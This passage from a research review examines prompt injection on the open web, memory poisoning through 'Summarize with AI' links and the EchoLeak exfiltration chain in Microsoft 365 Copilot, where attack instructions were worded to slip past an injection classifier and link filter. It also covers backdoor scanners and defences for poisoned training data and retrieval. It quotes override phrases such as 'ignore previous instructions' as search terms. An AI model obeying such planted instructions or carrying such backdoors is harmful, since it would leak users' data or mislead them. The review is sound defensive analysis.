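Both audits would be accurate, but the first is more useful for finding weaknesses and the second may be closer to what an ordinary user sees. A high rate on neglected subjects would not show that the network had changed the chatbot's answers in general. The search engine may have had no better pages to return. The planted documents in PoisonedRAG succeeded in a similar way, by filling most of the few places in the search results. Where good pages are missing, publishing accurate ones could help as much as blocking the network.

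### Hidden instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted web pages that contain instructions for AI systems. Their sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched it for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Because many pages only discuss prompt injection, they reviewed the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

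That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. On these figures, traps for AI agents are still rare on the open web, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes it as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

Website operators had written about 81% of the instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in user contributions such as comments.

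To study what the instructions were for, the researchers added 3,312 examples from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan devices connected to the internet. They had searched both services specifically for prompt injections, so these examples can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are. The counts below overlap because some instructions had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Example |
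|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
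| Obtain confidential information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's instructions |

Website owners write many of these instructions to keep AI crawlers away or waste their time. Khodayari and colleagues class a request for random numbers as offensive, but the owner may only want to spoil the data for a company that copied the page without permission. Counts of attacks on the web can therefore vary widely with the definition of an attack.

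About 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the information that a server sends with a page, and others were in comments in the page's code or in text the same colour as the background. An AI system may not receive them either. A pipeline that extracts only the main text of a page, for example, drops the headers.

The instructions often stayed in place for a long time. Among pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction. This does not show whether the total is growing, because the sample includes only pages that had an instruction in October 2025 and misses those whose owners had removed one before then.

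#### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of these, or 1.6%. Commercial models with undisclosed weights did so in 5 of 800 trials, while small open models did so in 50 of 1,200.

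Models followed the instruction more often when given the page as plain text (3.9% of trials) than as full HTML code (1.1%). The code can show that a passage is hidden, but in plain text it looks like part of the article. However, 20% of the HTML trials ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model.

The plain-text figure may also understate the danger of an instruction that reaches the model. Extracting the text removes headers and code comments, so in some of these trials the model probably never received the instruction. In six trials, the model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

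As a rough estimate from the two results, a model that read random pages from the crawl and followed 1.6% of the instructions it encountered would follow an instruction on about one page in 8 million. Most of those instructions would only make it write nonsense. The risk is higher for an agent that reads job applications or product pages, where people have a reason to plant instructions. The summary task also does not test what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

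#### Whether the instructions are becoming more dangerous

Google also scanned Common Crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, promotion, attempts to influence summaries or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were simple, and Google considered the file-deletion example unlikely to work. It did not find many of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

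Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute numbers. The increase could be from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be due to chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The size of the archive also varies between 2 and 3 billion pages a month, which could explain some of the increase if Google compared totals instead of rates.

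*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, reaches the more alarming conclusion that criminals are actively using hidden instructions, based on the company's own monitoring data. One page advertising supposed military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to delete a database, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

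These examples show that some people have more harmful aims than spoiling a crawler's data, but not that their instructions work. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in actual use, and it rates severity by what the attacker intended. A crude request to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if every model would refuse it. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples from live websites, including attempts to commit fraud and steal access keys. These prove that such pages exist but aren't enough to estimate how many there are.

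Khodayari's team, Google and Forcepoint all searched for familiar English phrases, so their results may agree partly because they missed the same instructions. An attacker who avoids those phrases, writes in another language or puts the instruction in an image would probably evade all three searches. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a website can show an instruction only to AI agents while sending the crawler a harmless page. The scans are good evidence that crude instructions are rare and mostly ineffective, but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

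### Instructions planted in assistants' memory

Some companies try to influence assistants through links instead of hidden text. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The companies worked in more than a dozen fields, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor.

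A typical link is behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a reader clicks it, the browser opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. If the assistant saves this as a preference, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the click. Companies do not need much skill to do this, because a free software package called CiteMET creates the buttons.

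The method differs from ordinary indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the assistant as the user's own request, so a defence that gives less authority to text from web pages may not apply. But the prompt is in the link itself, where conventional tools can examine it. Microsoft published searches that security teams can run on emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links to find URLs that point to an assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". A company could avoid these words, but here an existing security product can detect an attempt to manipulate an AI system.

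Microsoft counted only attempts. It does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft warns that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised", which is possible, but the count does not show how likely this is. The true number of companies could be much higher than 31, because a search of email traffic misses buttons that people encounter only on websites.

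In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, says that most demonstrations of memory poisoning still come from security researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. He expects attackers to adopt it later to quietly keep influence over a system.

This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, because all 31 companies were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminals trying to steal money or data. Marketers have adopted the simplest form of memory poisoning, while more elaborate attacks on agents, such as MINJA, are still known mainly from research. Criminals could use the same tools just as well, and a false note that directs payments to the wrong account would do more harm than one that recommends a recipe site.

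But Kasabji's assessment depends partly on what investigators can see. He points out that an attack through an ordinary web page or email may leave no malware or stolen password for security tools to find, and Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight adds that the damage may not appear for weeks or months. The small number of reports of criminal memory poisoning could therefore mean either that it is rare or that victims have not recognised it. Links in emails cannot show which is true, but the providers of AI assistants could learn more by checking a sample of saved memories for instructions that users did not knowingly give.

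## Incident reports and surveys of organisations

Scans of web and email traffic mostly count attempts. Incident reports can show what happened after the data entered a system, because the people who found or repaired the fault traced it from the input to the result. Too few detailed reports exist to calculate how often such failures happen, and those that exist are unrepresentative, because companies tend to publish an account when outside researchers have found the fault or customers have already noticed it.

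### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's confidential data to an outsider. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own emails, files and chats. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the discoverers' publications. On its way in and out, the attack passed several controls:

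- **Email security.** The message was plain text without malware, and companies accept mail from strangers. Reddy and Gujral assume that an ordinary spam filter would deliver it.
- **The injection detector.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch instructions aimed at Copilot. It would have caught a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions, so the researchers worded theirs as a business request to the human recipient.
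- **Copilot's permissions.** When the employee later asked Copilot about a confidential subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal files. It had the right to read both.
- **The link filter.** The email instructed Copilot to place the most sensitive details in a web address within its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
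- **The browser's list of permitted sites.** The address was that of an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically. The list would have blocked the attacker's server. However, it included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and this service passed the data on.

A company firewall would have recorded only an employee's computer contacting Microsoft, which is routine in an office that uses Microsoft 365. The employee would have received a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no clue to the source of the instructions.

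EchoLeak involved two confused deputies, which are trusted programs tricked into misusing their authority. Copilot used the employee's access on behalf of an attacker, and the Teams service, which was on the permitted list, fetched an address for the same attacker. Getting a trusted server to fetch an address is a familiar weakness in web software called server-side request forgery. So only part of the attack depended on a language model, and conventional security engineering could have stopped the data from leaving even if Copilot had obeyed the email.

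Accounts differ on how much data was at risk. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* limits it to whatever was in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and the files it had fetched. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as potentially everything Copilot could access, including OneDrive documents and Teams conversations. The narrower description is probably more accurate for a single conversation, because a model can only copy text it has received.

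#### Discovery and repair

Aim's researchers found the flaw through a deliberate search, which chief technology officer Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) took about three months of reverse engineering. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that Aim Labs disclosed several versions of the attack to Microsoft, and that the same technique may work on other assistants that retrieve documents.

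Microsoft needed several attempts to repair the Copilot vulnerability. According to The Decoder, the process took five months, with a first fix in April and new problems in May. Microsoft made the final change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public copy of the vulnerability record, gives no version number for the affected product, so customers could not use one to check whether their own Copilot was still vulnerable.

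Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from outside content. This blocks the known route for sending data out, but the model could still follow an attacker's instructions and leak data if the attacker finds another route.

Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the problem "before our customers were impacted", and Aim Labs repeats the assurance. Gruss was slightly more cautious, telling Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence of anyone being targeted. Microsoft was better placed than its customers to check, since any leaked data would have passed through one of its own services.

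EchoLeak is therefore a proven vulnerability in a widely used product, but no breach through it has been confirmed. Reddy and Gujral blur this distinction when they describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical, with "no confirmed real-world breaches", and EchoLeak as the case that changed this. EchoLeak did work against a commercial system with several defences, which is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test on a model. Aim Labs' claim that existing public guardrails do not address such attacks deserves more caution, because it also recommends its own guardrails.

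### Copilot flaws and planted memories in 2026

Microsoft has since disclosed other ways Copilot could leak information. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a "command injection" flaw that allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another leak. Microsoft had fully mitigated both on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act.

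Microsoft classifies both flaws as improper neutralisation of special elements, a category that also includes SQL injection. The category alone does not establish whether either flaw involved a hidden prompt, so these notices show that leaks from Copilot recur, but not that EchoLeak has recurred.

The closest thing to a production incident of memory poisoning in 2026 involved 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in people's assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft demonstrated the effect with a fictional website. After a user clicked the button, a popular assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source.

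Some companies did more than ask the assistant to trust them. The most aggressive prompts placed whole passages of marketing copy in its memory, and one promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Microsoft also warns that many of the companies' sites carry public comments, and that an assistant that trusts a site may give those comments more weight too, which the companies may not have intended.

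The most serious harm Microsoft describes is in its invented opening example, where a chief financial officer commits millions to a fictitious cloud provider because of a planted memory. Although Microsoft says this "isn't a thought experiment", it documents only attempts to plant recommendations, not any resulting purchases. Only users who suspect a planted memory would know to delete it in the assistant's settings, but doing so is easier than repairing a poisoned model.

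### Tay

Microsoft had an earlier and much more public failure in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a young American woman, on Twitter. Users sent it racist and political messages through the same reply function that everyone else used. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating such remarks within hours and eventually produced its own. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", took Tay offline and apologised. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released it again during testing on 30 March and had to shut it down a second time.

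Whether this was data poisoning depends on how Tay produced the remarks. A chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning from them, so the remarks that Tay composed itself are better evidence that the abuse had changed its behaviour, although a model can also pick up a tone from the current conversation. Microsoft learned of the problem almost at once because thousands of people could read the results. An office assistant that slightly favours one supplier does not have thousands of readers who could notice the problem.

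### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's outage did not involve an attacker, although its engineers at first suspected one. Cloudflare's servers sit between many websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a "feature file", a list of the traits it considers, which Cloudflare generates every five minutes and sends to its entire network.

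Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of work to make queries safer and more reliable. The program that built the feature file queried the database for a table's columns without specifying which of two underlying databases to use. Before the change the query returned one set of columns, but afterwards it also returned duplicates from the second database, and the program wrote them all into the file.

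The conventional controls had no reason to object. The program used an authorised account, the file came from Cloudflare's own database, and it travelled through Cloudflare's own distribution system. The servers that received it had set aside memory for up to 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded this limit, the software had no way to handle the error, and it crashed. (The published numbers do not quite fit together. Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120.)

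The effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's software handled their traffic. The newer version returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would also have turned away many real visitors. The second outcome is closer to the failures described in earlier sections, because the system stayed up but produced wrong results.

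#### Why it looked like an attack

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers needed about two hours to become confident of the cause. Several things misled them:

- Only part of the database had received the change, so the program sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error.
- Cloudflare's status page also went down, even though another company's systems hosted it. This was a coincidence, but it suggested that somebody was attacking both.
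- There had recently been a series of very large attacks that flood websites with traffic, and staff feared that this was another.
- The first visible symptom was a slowdown in a storage service that depended on the failing software.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on external monitoring, found that Cloudflare's servers were reachable but returned errors. This pointed to a fault in processing rather than in the network connection, but the monitoring could not identify the file responsible. The NSA's rule of thumb is that an abrupt change suggests an attacker and a gradual one suggests drift. This rule would have supported the engineers' wrong guess that the outage was an attack.

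At 14:24 Cloudflare stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 it had distributed an earlier, correct one. Most traffic then returned to normal, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. The outage also affected some of its security products. Many users could not log in through its access-control service, and its email filter temporarily detected spam less accurately because it lost a source of data on senders' reputations.

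Among other repairs, Cloudflare promised to check configuration files it generates as strictly as it would check user input. It also planned more switches for turning off a faulty feature across the whole network. The stricter checks address the cause directly, because the servers had accepted the file based on where it came from.

Cloudflare's feature file was structured data, however, so a program could have caught the duplicates by counting rows before sending the file out. No test that simple would catch a wrong pressure limit in a supplier's PDF. The incident is good evidence that trusted internal data can do great damage without an attacker, but weaker evidence about the difficulty of checking unstructured documents.

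None of these incidents involved vector drift, which would be less likely to produce this kind of record. A botched encoder upgrade causes no error page and would not normally receive a CVE number, because those identify security flaws in products. The company might rebuild its index without publishing anything. The absence of drift from these records could therefore mean that it rarely does harm or that it is rarely reported.

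### The claim that one in four organisations suffered poisoning

Surveys could in principle reach organisations that publish no incident reports. The most prominent figure comes from IO (formerly ISMS.online), which sells security and compliance management software. IO commissioned the market research firm Censuswide to survey 3,001 information security workers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents the results.

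Censuswide asked respondents which kinds of security incident their business had suffered in the previous year. The table shows the share of respondents who reported each type.

| Type of incident | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% |
| Phishing | 30% |
| Malware infection | 29% |
| Cloud breach | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% |
| Social engineering | 21% |
| Deepfake-powered attack | 20% |
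| Ransomware | 19% |

IO (2025) announced the result under the headline that one in four organisations "fall victim" to AI data poisoning. In its press release, IO warned of a threat to US businesses, although two-thirds of the respondents were British.

More respondents reported poisoning than ransomware, which should raise doubts about the ranking. Ransomware victims can hardly miss the attack, because it locks their files and demands money, but a poisoned model may behave normally for years. If the answers are right, about 780 organisations in this sample alone had suffered poisoning. For comparison, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents of all kinds for its 2026 list.

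The result also implies a very high rate among organisations that use AI. In the same survey, 79% said they had adopted technologies such as AI and machine learning. If only these organisations could have suffered poisoning, about a third of them did within a year (26/79). Many would have bought a finished model and never trained one, so they would have had no training data of their own for an attacker to alter.

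The question as printed does not define data poisoning, so a respondent might have counted a batch of mislabelled records, a document with false information or a chatbot's wrong answer. Muncaster describes poisoning more narrowly, as an advanced attack that can sabotage models and create backdoors. The survey also provides no evidence that poisoning has increased. Muncaster writes that it has replaced deepfakes, which fewer respondents reported than the year before, but his comparison of 2024 with 2025 does not include poisoning.

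Another answer casts doubt on the whole survey. 71% of respondents said that their business had been fined in the past 12 months for a data breach or for violating data protection rules. For 19% the fines came to between £251,001 and £500,000, and for 11% they were higher. If every respondent worked for a different organisation, these two groups would have paid at least £300 million. It is hard to believe that a sample of 3,001 ordinary businesses paid so much in a year. Some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly, and they may have done the same with the question on poisoning.

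### Why self-reports reveal so little

The large sample does not solve these problems. If the 3,001 respondents had been chosen at random, a result of 26% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in who was chosen, not for incorrect answers.

Two kinds of mistake affect the result. Some victims do not know that they are victims, and some respondents report an attack that never happened. Suppose *p* is the true share of organisations that suffered poisoning, *s* is the share of victims that notice and report it, and *f* is the share of the others that report it by mistake. Then

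reported share = *p* × *s* + (1 – *p*) × *f*

Very different situations can produce the same answer:

| Truly poisoned (*p*) | Victims that report it (*s*) | Others that report it by mistake (*f*) | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% | 26% |

The survey measured only the last column, so its results cannot show whether a problem affects one organisation in a hundred or most of them.

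Poor detection often suggests that the true number is higher than the reported one, but here it also makes the reports less credible. If only 10% of victims can recognise poisoning, correct reports cannot exceed 10% of the sample, even if every organisation is a victim. At least 16 of the 26 percentage points would therefore be mistaken reports. The laboratory results suggest that detection is difficult, since poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

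Respondents to the IO survey were much more optimistic, and 86% felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning. The question combines three abilities, and a company could be good at restoring an old model but unable to detect that the current one has been poisoned. The figures for phishing, deepfakes, AI-driven malware, disinformation and identity spoofing were all between 84% and 89%. These threats call for very different skills, so the similar answers probably reflect general confidence more than experience with each threat. More than half (54%) also agreed that they had adopted AI too quickly.

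Writers can also treat uncertain answers as positive ones. Muncaster cites an IBM finding that 11% of organisations with a data breach were unsure whether they had also had an incident involving employees' unauthorised use of AI, and concludes that they "probably did". Being unsure is compatible with having had such an incident, but is not evidence of one. A more useful survey would ask organisations that report poisoning what they found, how they found it and what they changed. Researchers could then separately count those that could not answer, whose reports would not necessarily be wrong.

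The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, an article about a report by the security vendor Darktrace, leads with the finding that 92% of security professionals are concerned about the impact of AI agents. Concern can rise because of news coverage as easily as because of attacks, so this figure does not measure how often incidents occur. Government departments have no product to sell, but their surveys take longer to appear. Researchers collected the data for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), a study of British businesses, charities and educational institutions by two UK government departments, DSIT and the Home Office, between August and December 2024, before Aim Labs found EchoLeak.

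Records of investigations are harder to inflate by mistake, because somebody has examined the evidence. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) draws partly on incident casework from the security company, which has more than 625,000 customer organisations. Sophos concludes that AI mainly helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent". This is difficult to reconcile with poisoning at a quarter of all organisations. But investigators usually start from an alert, a complaint or missing data, and a model that gives slightly altered answers may produce none of these.

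## Trials of defences from ingestion to action

An organisation has good reason to check data before using it, because it may never notice that its model or document store contains bad data. The cyber-security agencies of eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, say in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* that prevention often works better than detection for risks in AI data.

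Research on retrieval has concentrated on later stages. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 135 works, of which 64 mainly describe attacks and 56 mainly describe defences. In 42 of the attacks, the attacker starts by placing content in the store. Only four of the defences protect the store, and two of those trace a bad answer to its source after the damage is done. The survey probably undercounts entry controls, because signatures and file permissions are general security tools that a search for papers on RAG would rarely find. Still, few experiments support the measures that agencies recommend first.

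### Approved sources, hashes and signatures

The simplest entry control is a list of approved sources. The pipeline rejects documents from anywhere else, which greatly reduces the number of people who can plant one. But the list also excludes useful material, and it doesn't catch mistakes in documents from approved sources. Any sensible list would include the supplier in the earlier example, whose data sheet gave a valve's maximum pressure as 16 bar instead of 10.

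A hash recorded when someone reviews a file reveals later changes, but the eight agencies point out that it misses any made before the source published the file.

A digital signature proves who approved a file, not that its contents are true, so the faulty data sheet could carry a valid signature. If the supplier later signs a corrected sheet, both signatures are valid, and the pipeline needs another way to detect that the new sheet replaces the old one.

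The NSA and its partners recommend combining signatures with a record of changes. The creator signs the original data, anyone who revises it signs the revision, and a signed database logs every change without allowing anyone to overwrite earlier entries. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. Once somebody had found a bad document, the log would show what else came from the same source, though it would not identify the first bad document. The agencies acknowledge that organisations sometimes have to delete old material, which is a practical difficulty for this approach.

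They also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate from the supplier of a dataset or model, stating that the product is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it, so the buyer also needs to ask what the supplier tested and how.

Neither group of agencies reports a trial of these measures. The closest thing to a measurement of their drawbacks is Carlini and colleagues' finding that a strict hash check would have discarded 62% of the images still online in one dataset. Most of the discarded images had probably changed for harmless reasons.

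### Quarantine and agreement between websites

The eight agencies revised their guidance in March 2026. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the additions include advice to quarantine and test outside data. An organisation first stores the data on an isolated system, where automated tests check for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Staff move the data to internal systems only after it passes.

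Isolation protects against malware because a harmful file that runs on the isolated machine can't reach anything important, but it does not make false text easier to recognise. The value of quarantine against poisoning depends almost entirely on the test for poisoned data, which the agencies do not specify.

The waiting period could also help developers detect malicious edits. If a developer downloads a Wikipedia article twice, a few days apart, a malicious edit in the first copy that volunteers have since reversed will show up as a difference. The NSA and its partners recommend a similar delay before publishers release a snapshot, but they warn that reviewers may still miss subtle changes that look valid to a person and yet affect a model. Waiting also makes data less current, which matters far more for a price list than for an encyclopedia.

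For general web crawls, the NSA and its partners propose checking for agreement between sources. For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites instead of one. But a group that already runs many sites, such as the Pravda network, could easily meet that requirement. The rule would also discard accurate material that only one specialist site publishes. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets for now.

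### Commercial ingestion gateways

Some companies want to automate the decision to admit data. Open Source Watch describes one proposed product, the Voxiferi Ingress Gateway from the UK research group Voxiferi Labs. It would sit between a data source and an AI system and admit or quarantine each record.

The gateway first checks that a record has the expected fields, with values of the right types. It treats entries such as "N/A" and "unknown" as missing. It then scores how much of the record is valid and informative, estimates how much computing the record will require, and compares the results with limits the customer has set. It logs the decision but does not repair bad records.

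These are sensible checks for structured data. Voxiferi says the gateway can recognise duplicates, so a similar check might have stopped the file that caused Cloudflare's outage. But the gateway, like any schema check, would pass a valve record with the wrong pressure limit. It would also pass a false sentence in a free-text field unless a customer's rule happened to exclude it.

Voxiferi's larger claims remain untested. Its founder, Richard Morrell, argues that well-structured incoming data lets a small, cheap model perform at least as well as a huge cloud-based one. Open Source Watch notes that proving this would require benchmarks on real workloads, published methods and independent review. The company's chief technology officer, Steve Westmoreland, attributes every current AI incident to a failure to verify data at entry. That can't be true of every failure, since an encoder upgrade can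 ruin an index even when every document in it is genuine.

### Filtering and adding clean data

Developers can also remove suspicious documents from a dataset before training a model on it. The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection and other filters, but they call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and say they cannot yet prescribe a method for it.

How well a filter works depends on the type of poison. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would be easy to spot, because a language model assigns them very low probability. A filter that removes near-duplicates might also catch hundreds of documents generated from one template. The ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used to poison command-line agents is much harder to recognise. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that text written by a language model can be more fluent than genuine web pages,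 so a filter that removes improbable text may discard genuine pages and keep the poison. When poisoned documents are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly clean ones.

In May 2025 the NSA and its partners advised developers to add clean data so that it would "outnumber" the poisoned samples and the model would forget them. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which weakens the case for this advice. Extra clean text may still help against general damage to a model's quality, but it is a weak defence against a backdoor unless it contradicts the behaviour the attacker wants.

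### Training on separate partitions

Another approach limits how much of the system any one document can influence. Developers split the training data, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi proposed a version of this for image classifiers in 2020.

Suppose there are 51 partitions, and 40 of the models give answer A while 11 give answer B. A poisoned document sits in only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. After an attacker changes *n* votes from A to B, answer A survives if

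40 – *n* > 11 + *n*

This holds up to *n* = 14, when the vote is 26 to 25. The answer is therefore safe from any 14 added documents, whatever they contain, as long as adding them does not move the other documents to different partitions.

The guarantee covers only 14 poisoned documents, far fewer than 250, because it assumes that one document is enough to control a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few. If the same held for models trained on partitions, 250 documents spread evenly over 51 partitions would put only about five in each, and the backdoor would probably fail in all of them. An attacker who could choose the partitions would need to put perhaps 250 documents in each of 15, or 3,750 in total. Souly and colleagues did not test partitioned training, so these numbers are only estimates of what the defence might achieve.

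Each model learns from only about 2% of the data, and the system has to run all 51 models for every answer. Voting works best when there are only a few possible answers, because different models rarely write the same paragraph. The eight agencies recommend a less demanding use of the idea, in which developers investigate the data when the models differ, but warn that even this may be impractical for low-risk systems. Neither version helps if the same false claim appears in most of the partitions.

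### Scanning a finished model

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The eight agencies recommend file formats that store only weights and no executable code, and these formats rarely have significant disadvantages. They protect against malware in a model file, but not against altered weights.

The agencies also added performance testing to their guidance in 2026. They point out that a comparison with reference data is worthless if an attacker has tampered with that data too. Even with sound reference data, a standard test is unlikely to find a backdoor.

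Researchers have therefore built scanners that search for the trigger itself. Microsoft's 2026 *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It has the suspect model generate text freely, then ranks recurring strings by their effects on the model's output and internal attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8¹³).

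The scanner did less well with backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The method has no formal guarantee, and it may miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker has trained the model to recognise only in their exact form.

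*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step, sampling text freely from the model, on a backdoor triggered by messages that show an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 sampled texts related to the backdoor. This suggests that free sampling may reveal little about triggers that are a manner of writing rather than a fixed string. However, the test used short texts and did not cover the rest of the scanner.

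A different scanner examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a fixed statistical rule identified a word or word fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are very small by current standards. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the rule, the rule no longer ranked the trigger first overall but still ranked it first in at least one part of each network.

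Developers can also find a trigger without learning how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But switching off many of these features rarely stopped the language change. Other features, in the stream of information passed between layers, could suppress it.

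It may be easier to detect a backdoor at the moment it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, they distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation with an AUC above 0.99. Some worked without knowledge of the trigger. But the classifiers need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a provider's service can't run them itself.

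### Answering from each passage separately

The defences above do not protect a sound model from a false document that it retrieves. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the influence of each retrieved passage by having the model answer the question from each one separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can then change only one of the answers being combined, however persuasive it is.

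Suppose the index returns ten passages. Eight lead the model to answer that the refund limit is 30 days, which is correct. One leads it to answer 90 days, and one contains no answer. In the worst case, an attacker replaces passages that support 30 days with passages that support 90.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Correct |
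| 2 | 6 | 3 | Correct |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Wrong |

If the correct answer has *a* votes and its strongest rival has *b*, the correct answer still wins after *m* replacements as long as *a* – *m* > *b* + *m*, which here means *m* < 3.5. This guarantee holds whatever text the attacker writes, but it depends on how many honest passages contain the answer. If only one document in a company's index states the refund limit, the vote starts at 1 to 0, and a single planted passage can produce a tie.

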